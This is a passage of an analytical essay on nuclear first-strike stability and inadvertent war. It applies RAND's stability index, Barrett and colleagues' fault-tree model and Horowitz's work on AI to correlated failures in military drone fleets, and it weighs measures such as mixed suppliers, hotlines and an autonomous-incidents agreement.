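In RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, published in 1989, Glenn Kent and David Thaler proposed a method for judging nuclear forces by whether either superpower would see the other as motivated to strike first. Their index compares the cost of striking first with the cost of being struck first on each side, and multiplies the two ratios:

Index = (F_A/S_A) × (F_B/S_B)

An index of 1 means that neither side would gain by striking first, and lower values mean less stability. If both sides have a ratio of 0.60, the index is 0.36. If side A's drones then come to depend on one network and A's ratio falls to 0.40, the index falls to 0.24. If the same dependency also makes striking first less damaging for B, so that B's ratio falls to 0.40 as well, the index falls to 0.16.

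The product can also hide which side is more likely to strike. Ratios of 0.90 and 0.40 give the same index as two ratios of 0.60, though one leader in the first case is much closer to striking. Anyone using the index should therefore report both ratios.

Exchange calculations of this kind start from the number of weapons that survive a first strike. Unless the analyst also models the command system, they leave out the chance that the order to retaliate never arrives. Suppose 200 weapons survive and each has a 90 percent chance of receiving the order. On average 180 can retaliate, but if they all depend on one link, there is a 10 percent chance that none can. An opponent who knows about the shared link could decide that a first strike is worth the risk, despite the high average.

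In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found that the types of nuclear forces and the way each side based them affected stability more than their overall numbers, and that simply reducing the numbers could reduce stability. For drones, shared dependencies may likewise matter more than fleet size, since an opponent could still disable a fleet half the size by attacking the one network it depends on.

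Defences can also reduce stability. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences on either side would generally erode first-strike stability if they competed with the other side's missiles. The salvo threshold helps explain why. A defence that can stop 30 missiles makes little difference to a first strike of 300, but it could stop all 30 missiles that survive to retaliate, and so reduce the damage to the side that struck first. Kent and Thaler thought a thinner defence might handle accidental launches without eroding stability.

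### Wars that begin with a false alarm

A crisis can also turn into war when neither side wants to strike first, if one wrongly believes that the other has already struck. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* lists malfunctions, training exercises and weather among the events that a nation might misinterpret this way.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled the danger for the United States and Russia with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an event to the combinations of conditions that could cause it. In their tree, a warning system gives a false sign of attack, officers take it seriously enough to brief the head of state, and the head of state orders a launch. The rate of accidental wars is

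x = x₁ × p₁ + x₂ × p₂ + …

Here each numbered x is the yearly rate of one type of false alarm, and each p is the chance that such an alarm passes every later step and ends in a launch. The chance of at least one war starting this way in t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

Barrett and colleagues based their alarm rates on American records from 1977 to 1983. There were between 43 and 255 minor alarms a year, and either zero or two serious ones. They assume that in calm periods, satellites and radars must both indicate an attack before leaders consider launching. In a crisis, one unresolved alarm from one kind of sensor may be enough.

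NORAD, the command that runs the American warning system, was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs or jamming might have caused it. If 24 surveillance drones go silent together, the failure is passive and harms nobody directly, but a model should likewise allow commanders to count the silence as evidence of an attack.

The assumption of independence is the weak point in Barrett and colleagues' model when it is applied to joint failure. They assume that false alarms arrive at random and at a constant rate, and they set the chance of a crisis separately. They also treat the Russian warning system as roughly equivalent to the American one.

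Suppose satellites and radars each give a false indication one moment in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both give one at the same time one moment in 100 million. If 1 percent of the satellites' false indications have a cause that also produces one in the radars, such as faulty software that processes data from both, this happens about one moment in a million. Requiring both kinds of sensor to agree is then about a hundred times less protective than it would be if their errors were independent.

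Alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis. The middle figure in the American records is 149 minor alarms a year, which would mean eight or nine in a three-week crisis. There could be many more if forces on high alert ran their equipment harder and flew more drones, and officers would be most likely to believe alarms at such a time.

### Does AI make crises less stable?

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that AI's effect on crisis stability depends largely on how confident nuclear-armed states are that they could retaliate after an attack (a second strike). A confident state has little reason to accept unreliable AI for the sake of speed, but a state that fears losing its arsenal or its leaders in the first hour may automate its warning system or even the decision to launch. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would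 be more tempted to do this than the United States. Horowitz accepts that there is too little evidence to test the argument yet.

Joint failure among conventional drones could change that confidence if the drones track nuclear forces. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make mobile missile launchers vulnerable, partly because an attacker would have to track them all at once and strike before they moved. But suppose drones are following 20 launchers, and each launcher has a 95 percent chance of being in view at a given moment. All 20 are in view 36 percent of the time if the drones lose their targets independently, but 95 percent of the time if they always lose all 20 at once.

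On average, 19 launchers are in view in both cases. But one surviving launcher may be enough to deter an attack, and correlated tracking leaves no survivor most of the time. An attacker who can see whether the drones are working can wait until they are. The effect reverses if the fault is hidden, as when every drone mistakes the same kind of decoy for a launcher. The attacker would then discover the error only after striking, and fear of this would be a reason to hold back.

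Horowitz also describes how people at first overestimate a technology, may then trust it too little after accidents and disappointment, and with experience come to expect what it can actually do. Shared faults could disrupt this last stage. A military might learn its drones' average failure rate accurately over hundreds of missions without ever seeing them fail together. Its leaders would then underestimate the risk of many drones failing at once.

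Others expect speed and accidents to make crises more dangerous. Horowitz lists *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, as part of a growing literature on such risks. Klare reports that analysts worry AI-enabled systems may fail unpredictably and cause uncontrolled escalation, and that new weapons may blur the line between conventional and nuclear attack. In another version of the argument, states fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on warning, or authorise commanders to launch without further approval.

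Horowitz replies that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat. That is a good answer to concerns about faster warfare in general, but a weaker one to concerns about joint failure. A plan that allows for heavy losses over a week may be no use to a leader who loses 900 of 1,000 drones in an hour and doesn't know why.

Sceptics point out that militaries want weapons that work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control. RAND introduces its researchers' article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* with the advice "don't lose sleep". *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers in 2026, makes a similar case about nuclear weapons. CSIS adds that most of the literature emphasises risks such as flash wars more than the bargaining advantages a state could gain from processing more information.

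These positions are more compatible with joint failure than they may seem. A war can be improbable and still account for most of the expected harm, so a model with rare fleet-wide faults does not contradict "probably won't". People may also make every important decision themselves and still decide badly because their drones all misreported the same thing. But the sceptics' reliance on testing is less persuasive here, because a test programme can easily miss a fault that appears on one mission in a hundred. A single outage could also remove an information advantage, leaving leaders who depend on it worse off than those who never had it.

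### What a model can support

The results of Barrett and colleagues illustrate why a model can't supply a yearly probability of war. In their main case, the median chance of an inadvertent nuclear war was 0.9 percent a year and the mean was 2 percent. The 90 percent interval ran from 0.02 percent to 7 percent, so its upper end was 350 times its lower end.

History can't narrow that range much. By one count, the two countries' warning and launch systems had gone 37 years without such a war. That record would be almost certain if the yearly chance of war were 0.02 percent, but there would still be about a 7 percent chance of seeing it if the yearly chance were 7 percent.

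Some inputs also rest on very few cases. For events that had never happened, such as a launch in response to a false alarm, Barrett and colleagues used a formula that gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2) after n cases in which the event could have happened but didn't. They knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered a nuclear response to a false alarm, after Norway launched a scientific rocket in 1995. With one case, the formula would give an average launch probability of one in three, mainly because there are so few cases.

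Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share inputs. Barrett and colleagues note that their median is close to Martin Hellman's earlier estimate of about 1 percent a year for nuclear war from all causes. But they took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman, so the two results are only partly independent. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, covers a broader set of 14 interrelated scenarios, but adding scenarios also adds probabilities to estimate.

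It is usually safer to draw conclusions from comparisons within a model. Barrett and colleagues tested what would happen if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm. The median risk estimate fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent assuming that leaders might launch even in calm periods, and from 0.3 to 0.03 percent assuming that they would launch only in a crisis. The change lowered the estimated risk under both assumptions, though by different amounts.

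A modeller can compare two versions of a simulation more precisely by giving both the same random draws, so that the same faults occur at the same moments in each. Suppose the leader's belief crosses the first-strike threshold in 40 of 1,000 runs without a measure and 25 of 1,000 with it. If the two sets of runs used separate draws, a difference that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. If they used the same draws, and the measure prevented 18 crossings and caused 3 new ones, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 600 times.

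The precision of simulation results applies only to the simulated world. The Heritage Foundation (2026) used GPT-5.1 to generate simulations under different nuclear postures, randomising assumptions such as alliance cohesion and appetite for risk in each run. This tests how much the results depend on those assumptions, but the same language model interprets them every time. A bias in the model would cancel out of the comparison only if it affected every posture equally.

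A model can also support statements about thresholds. Suppose S rises steadily from 100 to 150 as the share of drones on one network rises from none to all, while F stays at 60. A leader who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of attack after an outage will strike once S exceeds 120, which happens when more than 40 percent of the drones share the network. This threshold depends on the assumed costs and belief, and a planner who disagrees with any of them can change it and recalculate.

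The most valuable results may be paths to war that nobody had considered. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, sees finding such paths as one use of the method for nuclear deterrence, despite significant challenges in applying it there. Davis similarly thought that models of leaders' decisions were useful mainly for making their reasoning explicit, because nobody could validate them against experience. For example, surveillance drones might fail and commanders might treat the silence as an attack, while the hotline is down because it uses the same satellites. Such a path is worth checking even if its probability is unknown.

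### Comparing ways to reduce the risk

Each measure in the table could improve stability, but each could also backfire. A model can test both effects.

| Measure | How it could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed suppliers | One fault or attack disables less of the fleet | A first strike becomes more dependable |
| Staggered updates | A new fault reaches only part of the fleet at first | Old faults stay in the other drones for longer |
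| Safe lost-link behaviour | Fewer drones attack by mistake during an outage | Cutting the network becomes a better way to disarm the fleet |
| Hotline | The owner can explain an accident | The opponent may take an early explanation for a lie |
| Autonomous-incidents agreement | Opponents know beforehand that accidents can happen | An attacker can pretend that a strike was an accident |

Adding a second supplier can lower the first-strike threshold if its only effect is to make the drones more reliable. In the earlier example, F was 82.5 and S was 150, so the threshold was 0.55. Suppose two suppliers each provide half the fleet, the two halves fail independently, and either half is enough for a first strike. The chance that the strike fails drops from 25 percent to about 6 percent, F falls to about 66, and the threshold falls to 0.44. To keep the threshold at 0.55, the second supplier would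 also have to reduce S to about 120, for example by using a different satellite network so that more drones survived an opening attack.

Staggered updates contain a fault only if it appears before the update reaches the whole fleet. If a tenth of the fleet gets a new version each day, a fault that appears within hours affects a tenth of the drones. A fault that appears only under enemy jamming will be in all of them by the tenth day, with no warning. A modeller should therefore test faults that appear in peacetime separately from those that appear only in combat.

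Choosing what drones should do when they lose their link is harder. Suppose drones that stop leave S at 150, because an opponent can disable the fleet by cutting the network. Drones that continue their task might reduce S to 110. With F at 60, the threshold is 0.40 for the fleet that stops and 0.55 for the one that continues. But the fleet that continues is more likely to cause the crisis by attacking something by mistake, or to keep fighting after a ceasefire. Drones that hold their position and fire only in self-defence might limit both this vulnerability and these risks, though they would still have to recognise an attack correctly.

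A hotline can help prevent retaliation by lowering p. In the earlier example of drones firing across a border, the owner's statement that it was an accident lowered the victim's estimate of an ordered attack from 50 to 34 percent, while a recall lowered it to 6 percent. If the victim expects an ordered attack to continue, these figures can stand in for p. With a threshold of 0.40, a phone call is enough to prevent retaliation, but with a threshold of 0.30 only the recall is. The call also requires that the owner has traced the fault in time and that the line works when the drones' network doesn't.

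An autonomous-incidents agreement would prepare both sides before anything went wrong. Horowitz proposes modelling it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which he thinks mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict through notification and information sharing. The new agreement would encourage states to share information about AI-enabled systems in the field. Horowitz expects it to work best in peacetime. Nobody can see from outside how autonomous a system is, and states may worry that disclosure would reveal their capabilities or help a rival improve its own systems.

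In a model, such an agreement would change how likely the victim thinks a shared fault is. In the border example, if the victim puts that chance at 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, its estimate of the chance that the attack was ordered falls from 91 to 50 percent. With a threshold of 40 percent, the victim would still strike, but a phone call could then bring the second estimate below the threshold. Starting from 91 percent, the same call would lower that estimate only to 84 percent.

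The agreement would also help an attacker who wanted to disguise a real strike as a malfunction. Barrett and colleagues similarly note that their own proposals reduced the risk of accidental war in their model but still needed to be checked for their effect on deliberate war. A modeller should therefore test every measure against both an opponent who has had an accident and an opponent who is faking one.
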